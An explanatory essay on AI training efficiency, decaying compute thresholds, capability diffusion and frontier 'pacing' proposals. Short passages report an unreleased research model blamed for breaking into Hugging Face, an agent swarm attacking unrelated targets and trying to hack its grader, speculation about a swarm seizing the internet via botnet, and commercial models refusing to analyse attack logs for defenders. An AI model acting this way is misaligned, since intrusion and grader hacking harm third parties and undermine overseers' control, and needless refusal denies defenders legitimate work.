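If training had become ten times more efficient every year, it would have improved a millionfold in the roughly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. The slower rate estimated by Ho and colleagues still implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues looked for the advances responsible for it.

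They began with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much it contributed. They replaced one component at a time in a small modern transformer with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. They tested five kinds of component, such as the optimiser, which decides how to adjust the weights after each step. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than half, and the choice among common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

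The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains, including the gain from switching from an older design to the transformer, gave a 21.7-fold increase in efficiency, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient. Including published estimates for advances the team hadn't tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

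Next they tested whether the gains grew with scale. They trained three kinds of network at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million weights: a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer without most of the later improvements, and an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before Google introduced the transformer in 2017.

As compute increased, the modern and retro transformers improved at almost the same rate, so the later improvements helped about equally at different sizes. The LSTM improved more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

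Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to *C* to the power −α for the LSTM and −β for the transformer, where *C* is compute and β is larger than α. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain then grows in proportion to *C* to the power 1 − α/β. If α/β were 0.6, a hundred times as much compute would make the gain about six times as large without any change in the method.

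A second advance, a better way to divide compute between model size and training data, also mattered more at larger scales. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on making models larger. Two years later a DeepMind team showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers should increase training data as quickly as model size. The two approaches give similar results for small models but increasingly different results as models grow.

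Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to the transformer gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla recipe 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. The combined gain is roughly 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. Because these gains multiply, the fair way to divide them up is on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer and the Chinchilla recipe, the two changes whose gains depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total. At 10¹⁶ operations, the whole period's progress might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

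Any single figure for *g* is hard to interpret because it depends on the baseline. Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which use only some of their weights for each token, appear to gain about 63 per cent a year in efficiency over an LSTM as developers scale them up. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the same models stay exactly twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. With an LSTM as the baseline, scaling alone could therefore look like rapid progress for years after researchers had stopped inventing anything.

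The main weakness of this work is the small scale of its experiments. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the final figures extend a curve more than a hundred-thousandfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* quotes a total of 6,930-fold from an earlier version of the paper, twice the current figure, though the part that doesn't depend on scale was 2.6-fold in both versions. A better-tuned LSTM might also narrow the gap. The team ran no experiments on data, which Epoch AI considers one of the two main sources of progress. Epoch AI points out that models improved during a recent year when training compute hardly grew, and better data explains this more easily than larger scale does.

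A check on a small model gives a similar result. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, a program called nanochat can train a model as good as GPT-2 for $73, while OpenAI's original run in 2019 cost about $43,000. The essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware. That leaves a gain of about 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is slower than threefold a year. The essay guesses that better data contributed the most to this gain, a factor of 8, with improvements to the learning method contributing a factor of 5 and better use of the hardware the rest.

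### Compute at the frontier, efficiency below it

Gundlach and colleagues studied tiny models in a laboratory. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, instead analysed 809 models that developers had released between October 2022 and March 2025. They asked how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from compute and how much from better methods. Their regression has this form:

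log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)), where *s* is the score corrected for guessing. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise *s* from 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. The period effect measures the contribution of methods that spread across the whole field, and the developer effect measures what one company does better than others, its "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to a single model.

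Dividing an effect in the regression by 0.79 gives the equivalent increase in compute as a power of ten. The period effect for the latest models is 0.69, so progress shared across companies had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10 to the power 0.88, or 7.5. That is about 3.5-fold a year, measured from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last, which is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate. Efficiency differed much more between companies than between periods. The regression estimates that Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient as small developers, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient. Even within one company, an efficient model could get 41 times as much from its compute as an inefficient one.

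At the frontier, however, compute mattered most. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30 per cent, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85 per cent. In the regression, compute accounts for 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, which would have been enough on its own to produce the whole improvement. Better methods also helped, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, which cancelled the benefit.

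This result depends partly on an outsider's estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. That looks high, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶. Even if the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, compute would still account for about 2.1 points of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without models from that source, and scale remained the main driver.

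Below the frontier, Mertens and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Among major developers, the least compute used to reach a score of 15 per cent fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's small Minitron 4B. At the prices above, the cost of the run fell from about $240,000 to under $5,000. With smaller developers included, the compute fell nearly 8,000-fold. If both declines took the whole period from January 2023 to March 2025, they amount to about 6-fold and 60-fold a year, roughly the same spread as in the other estimates.

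The larger falls are partly due to developers building on models that already exist. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the remainder to imitate the original, and the 50-fold figure leaves out the compute used to train the original. This omission hardly matters for containing an existing capability, because the larger model exists and later developers can use it, but it matters a great deal for predicting what someone could do without such a model.

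Mertens and colleagues used data that end in March 2025. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning and into training models to work as agents, so the data can't show how much of today's frontier performance comes from compute. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models because they had no figures for inference compute. When they added these models, frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions, so scores on it are weak evidence of whether a model can finish a long piece of software or break into a network. Compute explained a smaller share of frontier performance on difficult mathematics, about 73 per cent.

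Efficiency gains do little to help a newcomer take the lead, because the leader can use the same methods with more chips. Suppose every developer's compute grows fivefold a year, as it has for the largest models, and efficiency grows threefold. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is then ln(10) ÷ ln(15) years behind, or about ten months, compared with 17 months if efficiency stood still. The lag is longer if the follower does not learn of each method at once, or if the methods work best at large scale.

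But a company, or a criminal group, that only wants last year's capability benefits from the whole gain. It doesn't have to outrun anybody.

### How a compute threshold decays

A law that applies above a fixed amount of training compute covers less each year. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, the threshold needed to catch it later depends on *g*:

| Yearly gain | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
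|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²³ |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 10²³ | 10²¹ |

It is hard to believe that 10²¹ operations, or about $2,000 of compute, will be enough to train today's best model in 2031, and a rate measured over two years is a poor guide to the next five. But even at a gain of 3, training an equally capable model in 2031 would take no more compute than volunteers have already used in their largest training runs over the internet.

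Barnett expects this to cause problems in two stages. At first, governments have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction brings more companies under the rule. Later, the necessary compute becomes so small that inspectors can't find the clusters that could supply it. In Barnett's extreme case, someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, and he thinks controlling compute would then probably be infeasible. One H100, a much better chip, does about 9 × 10²¹ operations in a year at 30 per cent utilisation. If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, one H100 could produce it with a year of training in about eight years' time if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, or in about four years' time if it falls by a factor of 10.

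American officials had to keep raising their limits on computer exports because ordinary machines became so fast. A compute threshold meant to cover only the largest AI models would also need to rise. But a threshold meant to cover models with a particular dangerous capability has to fall, because reaching that capability takes less compute over time. A legislature that wants to cover both will need two thresholds. Lowering a threshold is politically harder than raising one, since each reduction covers companies that were exempt the year before.

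A threshold on training compute also misses improvements that come from running a model for longer. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as they would have with ten times the pre-training compute. Barnett thinks governments may have to monitor inference too if enough of it can make a permitted model dangerous, though very heavy use might still need a large cluster that they were already monitoring.

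*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a compute threshold would decay more slowly than the usual estimates suggest if governments enforced it and nobody could train a larger model. Using the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, it compares a world where compute kept growing from 2017 to 2025 with one where it stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency doubled about every seven months in the first and every thirteen months in the second. Almost all of the slower gain came from the switch to the transformer, so the rate would be lower still without another invention of that size.

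A doubling every thirteen months is a *g* of about 1.9, the same as the nanochat comparison gives. At that rate, a thousandfold fall takes almost eleven years instead of 6.3. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than its supporters have assumed. One proposed treaty, for example, would set the cap at 10²⁴ operations and is based on a threefold fall each year in the compute needed for a given capability.

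The much faster falls that Scher and Mertens and colleagues measured don't contradict this, because many of the later models were trained with the help of stronger ones. If governments imposed a cap today, smaller developers could still use existing frontier models in this way, at least through their published outputs, and could probably keep catching up with them at something like the faster rate. But for a capability that no model yet has, there would be no stronger model to train from, and developers would have to rely on better methods alone. A cap would therefore do more to delay new dangerous capabilities than to keep existing ones rare.

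### From the frontier to a gaming computer

Better training also reduces the hardware a finished model needs, because it puts more capability into fewer weights. A model with few enough weights fits on a single graphics card. Epoch AI's latest estimate, published in August 2025, is that anyone with a top gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier.

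Epoch AI compared small open-weight models with frontier models on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, a combined index, and a website where people vote for the better of two answers. OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on the combined index in December 2024. Less than eight months later, a Qwen model with 31 billion weights scored 53. At 4 bits per weight, it needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which the gaming card easily has. But the Qwen model scored lower than o1 on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, with 71 per cent against 75. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer.

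*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that could run on Apple's most expensive laptop, which had 128 gigabytes of memory throughout. The best model's score on an index of benchmarks rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. A model that scores 40 isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 20, so the article's claim that intelligence doubled every 10.7 months means little. The latest model also fits on the laptop only when heavily compressed, and may perform worse than the original as a result. Still, the owner of such a laptop could run a far better model two years later without buying new hardware.

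Many more people could use a capability once it can run on consumer hardware. Millions already own gaming graphics cards and, unlike a cloud company's customers, don't need anyone's approval for what they run.

The estimate covers only the compute needed to run a model. A developer with far more compute than a gaming card provides still had to train the Qwen model and decide to publish it. The 6-to-12-month lag would grow if developers stopped publishing small models, even if efficiency kept improving at the same rate.

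### Whether limits on compute would slow research

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a limit on compute might slow the efficiency gains that undermine the limit. Barnett doubts it would slow them much. Of the 36 advances in his catalogue, nine needed almost no training because they only made existing calculations run faster. Even a limit of eight H100s would have blocked only about half of the 36. He infers that American export controls are unlikely to slow this kind of research in China, where researchers already have enough chips for it.

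The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a machine with eight chips. Repeating them on rented modern chips would cost around $75. So no compute limit that a government would seriously consider would have prevented the transformer, the most valuable advance in Gundlach and colleagues' study.

But these figures include only the experiments reported in the paper that introduced each advance. They leave out failed attempts, later tests on larger models, and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI. The more demanding advances have also been taking more compute each year. Barnett projects that if this continues, a typical one would take 10²⁴ operations by 2028, and that a cap near that level might slow research. Researchers would adapt, though, by stopping unpromising experiments sooner and looking for methods that suit small models.

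Gundlach and colleagues are more optimistic than Barnett that limiting compute would slow progress, mostly because they measure something different. Barnett counts how many advances researchers could have discovered under a cap, giving a tiny improvement the same weight as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues measure how much compute the advances save, and most of that saving appears only in large training runs. Under a strict cap, researchers could still have invented the transformer in 2017 without getting most of its benefit.

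*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simplified model to explore an extreme case of this. Capability grows with the product of training compute, *T*, and algorithm quality, *A*, but improvements in *A* help only while *A* is smaller than *T*. If *T* stops growing, capability rises to *T*² and stays there, however good the algorithms become. Real progress is unlikely to stop so abruptly. The paper suggests that researchers with fixed compute might turn to methods that make better use of small training runs, as university groups already do.

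A cap on compute would therefore probably slow the gains more than it slowed the discoveries. Barnett thinks governments would also need to restrict some research to hold back AI for more than a few months. Forethought thinks the evidence on scale makes such restrictions less necessary, as long as the cap holds.

The opposite policy, which lets training runs grow while trying to hold back better algorithms, looks much less promising. Forethought cites a plan called *AI 2040* that would raise the largest runs from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² by 2035 while slowing progress in algorithms. At that scale, even a poor implementation of a good idea might beat the existing method a hundredfold, which would be hard for researchers to miss and for a government to keep secret.

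## How long restraint at the frontier delays the spread of a capability

If a developer trains a model with a dangerous capability and withholds its weights, others may still get the capability through a competitor's open release, theft, distillation or independent work. The fastest of these routes mostly determines how long the capability stays rare, so closing a slower one may achieve very little.

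### Who reaches a capability first

As training gets cheaper, existing capabilities spread and new ones become possible. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect. In the access effect, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In the performance effect, a given budget buys better performance each year, so the developers with the largest budgets can do things nobody could do before.

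A developer that invests *i* dollars gets performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). The function *f*ₕ gives the number of operations those dollars buy, which rises as chips improve, and *f*ₐ gives the performance those operations produce, which rises as methods improve.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a large developer, a smaller company and an individual. The table adds invented numbers to that example. It assumes that a capability takes 10²⁷ operations today, that compute budgets stay fixed, and that everyone learns of better methods at once. The costs are based on $2 per chip-hour and 30 per cent utilisation.

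| Developer | Largest affordable training run | Cost | Wait if the compute needed falls threefold a year | Wait if it falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | 10²⁶ operations | $190 million | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| Smaller company | 10²⁴ operations | $1.9 million | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| Individual | 10²¹ operations | $1,900 | 12.6 years | 6 years |

When the smaller company reaches the capability, the large developer can already train a model with 100 times as much compute. The capability has spread, but the large developer is as far ahead as before. In practice, leading developers may pull further ahead, because they have increased their budgets faster than others and now keep more of their methods private.

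The largest developers are therefore likely to encounter most dangers first, which gives them a chance to test for a dangerous capability and warn others before it spreads. They may still fail to contain it. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commey (2026) reports in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that OpenAI's investigation attributed the break-in mainly to one of its own unreleased research models. OpenAI had earlier linked the break-in to internal cyber tests run with reduced safeguards.

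Some dangers may first appear outside the frontier. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth as many as GPT-3. A specialised biological model that helps someone design a pathogen could come from a university laboratory.

A lead also matters less once performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can improve accuracy only slightly. Similarly, if a weak model is already good enough to help someone make a toxin, the leader's stronger model doesn't make the weak one safer, and the stronger model may not be able to find a cure.

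Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that preventing the spread of a fixed capability is the wrong main goal beyond a couple of years, because the capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. The alternative is to use the "adaptation buffer", Toner's term for the time between the first demonstration of a capability and wide access to it, as described in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Helen Toner*.

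### How the routes add up

Commey offers a simple way to estimate how long that buffer lasts. Each route to a capability has a rate, which is the chance per month that it succeeds if it hasn't already. A rate of 1/12 a month means an average wait of 12 months. If the routes are independent and their rates never change, the rates add:

*λ* = *λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + *λ*₃ + …

The average wait for the first success is 1 ÷ *λ*. Suppose a company could get a capability from a competitor's open-weight release after an average of 6 months, by distillation after 12, or by independent work after 24. The monthly rates are 4/24, 2/24 and 1/24, so *λ* is 7/24 and the average wait is 24 ÷ 7, or about 3.4 months. This is shorter than the 6-month average for the fastest route because a slower route sometimes succeeds first.

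| Routes still open | Combined monthly rate | Average wait | Chance of still waiting after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release, distillation, independent work | 7/24 | 3.4 months | 3% |
| Distillation, independent work | 3/24 | 8 months | 22% |
| Independent work | 1/24 | 24 months | 61% |

Closing one route by which a capability spreads adds more delay when the other routes are already closed. Stopping distillation adds 16 months if nobody publishes comparable weights, but only 1.4 months if open release continues.

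The same is true of security against theft. Suppose theft is a fourth route, with an average wait of ten years. If all the other routes are open, adding theft shortens the overall wait by only about three days. If only independent work is left, it shortens the wait from 24 months to 20.

If a company needs both chips and expertise to develop a capability independently, it has to wait for whichever comes later, so withholding either one is enough to block that route. This helped Britain's textile controls in 1783, when Philadelphia had a smuggled spinning mule but nobody who could assemble it.

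### Why real routes are not independent

The example above gives the company a 25 per cent chance of getting the capability in the first month. That may be reasonable if a competitor is about to publish its weights, but a company that starts from scratch can't finish a large model in a few weeks. A constant rate therefore overstates the early risk from slower routes, though it could be about right later.

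The routes also affect one another. A former employee who explains a training method can help both a company that works independently and one that distils. A chip shortage slows both. An open-weight release provides a base model for distillation, so stopping such releases could close that route and also slow distillation.

Suppose a single cause governs all three waits, so that a follower who is slow by one route is equally slow by the others. Open release then always comes first, and the average wait with every route open is 6 months instead of 3.4. Closing open release raises the average to 12 months, a gain of 6 months instead of 4.6. Closing distillation too raises it to 24 months, the same as in the earlier calculation.

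Closing a route can also push effort into the others. If a government can no longer distil a model, it has a stronger reason to steal the weights. Commey lets each actor choose how hard it tries, but leaves out shocks that affect several actors at once and competition between actors for the same chips or staff. The simple sum could therefore overstate or understate the delay from a real policy.

Nobody has measured how quickly AI capabilities reach the organisations that would use them. Open-weight models trail the frontier by several months, but that lag doesn't include the time a criminal group or a hospital takes to find a suitable model and get it working. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3, so a small organisation could download the weights the day they are released and still be unable to use them.

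### Whom withholding delays

Restraint may delay defenders more than attackers. A foreign intelligence service might steal a closed model's weights or use a comparable foreign model, whereas a small company that maintains important software may have no substitute. Commey finds that withholding a model gives sophisticated attackers an access advantage over defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster than the defenders do.

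The result comes from adding up the time that each group has the capability, with earlier time counting for more. If *λ* is a group's yearly rate of finding a substitute and *ρ* is the discount rate, the group's total under restriction is

*A* = *λ* ÷ (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*))

Immediate release would give the group a total of 1 ÷ *ρ*, and under restriction it keeps a share *λ* ÷ (*λ* + *ρ*) of that total. In Commey's illustrative case, attackers wait an average of 1.05 years and defenders 1.43 years, and *ρ* is 0.35. Attackers keep 73 per cent and defenders 67 per cent, so defenders lose more from restriction than attackers do.

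For example, after the break-in at Hugging Face, the company's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions. The commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the work with Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Commey cautions that the case doesn't show publishing more weights would have prevented the attack.

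A relative advantage for attackers doesn't mean that release would be better. Withholding can still delay a serious attack by a year, and that year may be worth more than what defenders lose. There are also many opportunistic attackers who would use a dangerous model if it were easy to get but wouldn't steal or train one. Release helps them most, as Commey's rates imply:

| Group | Chance of having the capability after a year of restriction | Increase from immediate release |
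|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers with no substitute | About 0% | About 100 percentage points |

The table also treats the capability as equally useful to everyone. In one of Commey's counter-examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers, so release adds more to their expected capability than to the defenders'. The developer also can't recall the weights if release turns out to be a mistake.

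Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, giving selected defenders early access in 31 per cent, keeping control in 18 per cent and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the analyst's choices. Keeping control came out best in only 8 per cent of cases with a narrower range of assumptions and 32 per cent with a wider one.

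A delay helps defenders only if they use it in time. Suppose selected defenders get a model first and deploy protection at a yearly rate *μ*, attackers find substitutes at a rate *λ*, and the developer publishes the weights after *τ* years. The chance that the defenders finish before either event is

*μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − exp(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

In Commey's main case, where defenders take an average of 4.8 months to deploy protection, a one-year head start works about 70 per cent of the time. A two-week head start, which is how long Zhipu held back GLM-5.3, works only about 9 per cent of the time. If defenders took two years on average and attackers three months, even an unlimited head start would work about 11 per cent of the time.

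### Delaying creation and delaying spread

All these waits begin after someone has trained the model, because until then there are no weights to steal or publish and no answers to distil. Delaying the model's creation by a year therefore delays every later copy by a year, however many routes there are and even if nobody has thought of some of them. In the example with three routes, closing the fastest one delayed the company by only 4.6 months on average.

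A developer working independently doesn't need a copy of the leader's model, so the leader can delay the model's creation only until the next developer can train it, unless that developer also holds back. If the leader could train the model today and its nearest competitor could do so in nine months, a year of restraint by the leader alone would delay creation by nine months, and copying would start then.

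The next developer may take longer to build a capability without the leader's help. Competitors learned from OpenAI's announcement of o1, for instance, that reasoning models worked, which they would otherwise have had to discover for themselves. A competitor's current lag therefore tends to understate how long the leader can delay a capability by not creating it at all, especially if the competitor relies on distilling the leader's models.

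A pause also becomes harder to maintain the longer it lasts, because the compute needed to train the dangerous models keeps falling and more developers can afford to break the pause. Pilz and colleagues think a coordinated pause is likely to work only while few actors can train these models, and that a long pause might require global coordination and strict oversight of compute.

When the pause ends, the capability may spread faster than it would have without the pause, because more developers can reproduce it almost immediately. Everyone still gets it later, but the adaptation buffer, the time between its first appearance and its wide spread, is shorter.

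Time is somewhat more useful after a model is created than before. Before a model exists, governments can improve general defences, but they have to guess what it will be able to do. Afterwards, they can test it and use it to look for flaws in important software. Delaying creation also delays the benefits. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) raise this drawback in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* for limits on both development and spread, and add that such limits become less feasible as more developers appear. For a capability that defenders could use well, delaying spread to attackers may be better than delaying creation. But if even the first copy could escape human control, only delaying creation helps.

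### When AI speeds up AI research

AI now does some of the research that produces new AI, which may change how long leaders stay ahead. Pilz and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, suggesting that a leader with plenty of compute could run many automated researchers, which would find ways to get more from the same compute.

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data over eleven weeks. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

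METR's estimate of the speed-up fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic may have been improving faster than the others, but METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores could instead have been too low, or its models less tuned to benchmarks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

AI must have sped up the researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If the two had contributed equally and training compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of improvement. Finding better methods takes labour and compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter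 equally and the supply of compute for experiments doesn't change, improving methods three times as fast takes nine times as much labour.

Cotra estimates roughly four to nine times for the start of the speed-up, and perhaps ten times now, because the easiest discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. If better models keep making researchers faster, the speed-up could compound, though the need for experiments and the growing difficulty of new discoveries both counteract this.

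For the length of a lead, it matters a great deal whether followers speed up too. Suppose a follower starts six months behind and the leader then doubles its pace. A year later, the follower's position depends on its own pace:

| Follower's pace compared with before | Age of the leader's model that the follower matches | Time the follower needs to match the leader's latest model |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9 months | 18 months |
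| 1.5 times | 6 months | 8 months |
| Twice | 3 months | 3 months |

If only the leader speeds up, it could withhold its latest capability for 18 months before this follower reached it independently. If both double their pace, the leader could do so for only three months, down from six, because the follower covers the same distance in half the time.

Compute gives the leader an advantage. In Cotra's simple model, a follower with a tenth of the leader's experiment compute and equally good labour would find new methods about a third as fast. If AI does most of the labour, the follower needs chips for that too, and its rate could fall to about a tenth of the leader's. The leader can also use its best models before anyone else. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the acceleration it describes is much clearer in data that include Anthropic's unreleased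 models than in data on public models alone.

But followers don't have to repeat every discovery. An AI system might need thousands of chips to find a better training method, but a person could then explain that method in an afternoon. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report suggest that at least some of this knowledge is easy to copy. A model that can do research is also a more valuable target for theft, though a thief would still lack the leader's chips.

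The leaders' advantage in unreleased models will probably grow as long as they have most of the compute and keep their methods private. The public evidence for this is limited, because METR studied only one company and was uncertain how to interpret much of what Anthropic redacted. A longer lead would let the leaders withhold a capability for longer before an independent competitor caught up, but a single theft or open release could still end the delay.

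## Restraint at the frontier only, nowhere, or more widely

Leading developers can probably keep a new capability to themselves for some months, but people disagree about whether that is worth doing and how much control it justifies. Some would restrain only the most capable models. Others think restraint achieves too little to justify its drawbacks, and would put the effort into making society harder to damage. People who want wider restraint would limit training, chips and some research before anyone builds a model that could cause a catastrophe, because they doubt that anyone could contain it afterwards.

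### Slowing only the leaders

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers must slow down because AI was increasingly building its own successors. Under what he calls "pacing", companies continue training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators check that they have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined possible legislation and again rejected a pause, which he considers infeasible and also undesirable, since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

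Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises what the legislation would contain:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
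- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.
- A speed limit would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, a much more capable model might have to wait before helping to build the next one.
- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

People who favor concentrating on these companies expect new dangers to appear first in the largest training runs. The break-in at Hugging Face in July, which OpenAI traced mainly to one of its own unreleased models, fits that expectation and shows that a model can do harm before its developer releases it. Amodei describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system grading it. He worries, though this is his own guess, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet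 with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

A specialised biological model could be dangerous after a far smaller training run than a frontier model's. To cover such exceptions, Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would have regulators rate a system on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. The strictest of these ratings would determine who could have the system, so a small model for biological design could face the same limits as a frontier model, but only if regulators knew it existed.

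Governments can also find and block large training runs more easily than small ones because large runs use more chips, but they can't easily see what a company does with a finished model. In satellite images, a data centre looks the same whether its models are improving their successors or doing other work. Amodei proposes using the embedded evaluators to address this, much as regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators. They could report a violation, but the company could ignore the report unless a law gave somebody the power to act on it.

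Few parties would have to agree, and many of their employees say they want an agreement. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He quotes a count, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. SpaceX's AI staff were missing from the signatories.

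Signing is easy, and the companies have other reasons to want rules. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* points out that Anthropic called for the option of a pause days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Sceptics see such warnings as a way to draw regulators' attention to the frontier while Anthropic keeps racing towards it. A commercial motive doesn't make the warnings false. Amodei's rules would bind Anthropic too, but because they would bind its competitors equally, his support for them is weak evidence of what Anthropic would give up on its own.

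Passing a law is harder than collecting signatures. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that in July members of both parties introduced a bill to require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation. Companies that tried to agree on a slower pace might break competition law, so they need the government's help even for a voluntary arrangement.

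Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would be enough to greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their systems reliably do what people intend. In his view a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act as agents or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, and researchers would have had little to study, though they have plenty now.

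Open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by about four to six months on public tests, much less than two years. In Commey's illustrative figures, defenders take 4.8 months on average to deploy protection. If their chance of finishing is the same each month, they would be ready within four months 57 per cent of the time and within six months 71 per cent of the time. They would have that long only if attackers stole nothing sooner. This delay is useful against ordinary misuse. But Amodei wants the time before the dangerous model exists, so he also has to slow the developers who would otherwise build it next.

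For this reason Amodei would combine domestic rules with strict limits on chip exports, China's remote access to data centres and distillation. These measures fit his aims, but they make the name "frontier only" a little misleading, because his plan also depends on restricting companies well behind the frontier, such as a Chinese start-up that rents a few thousand chips.

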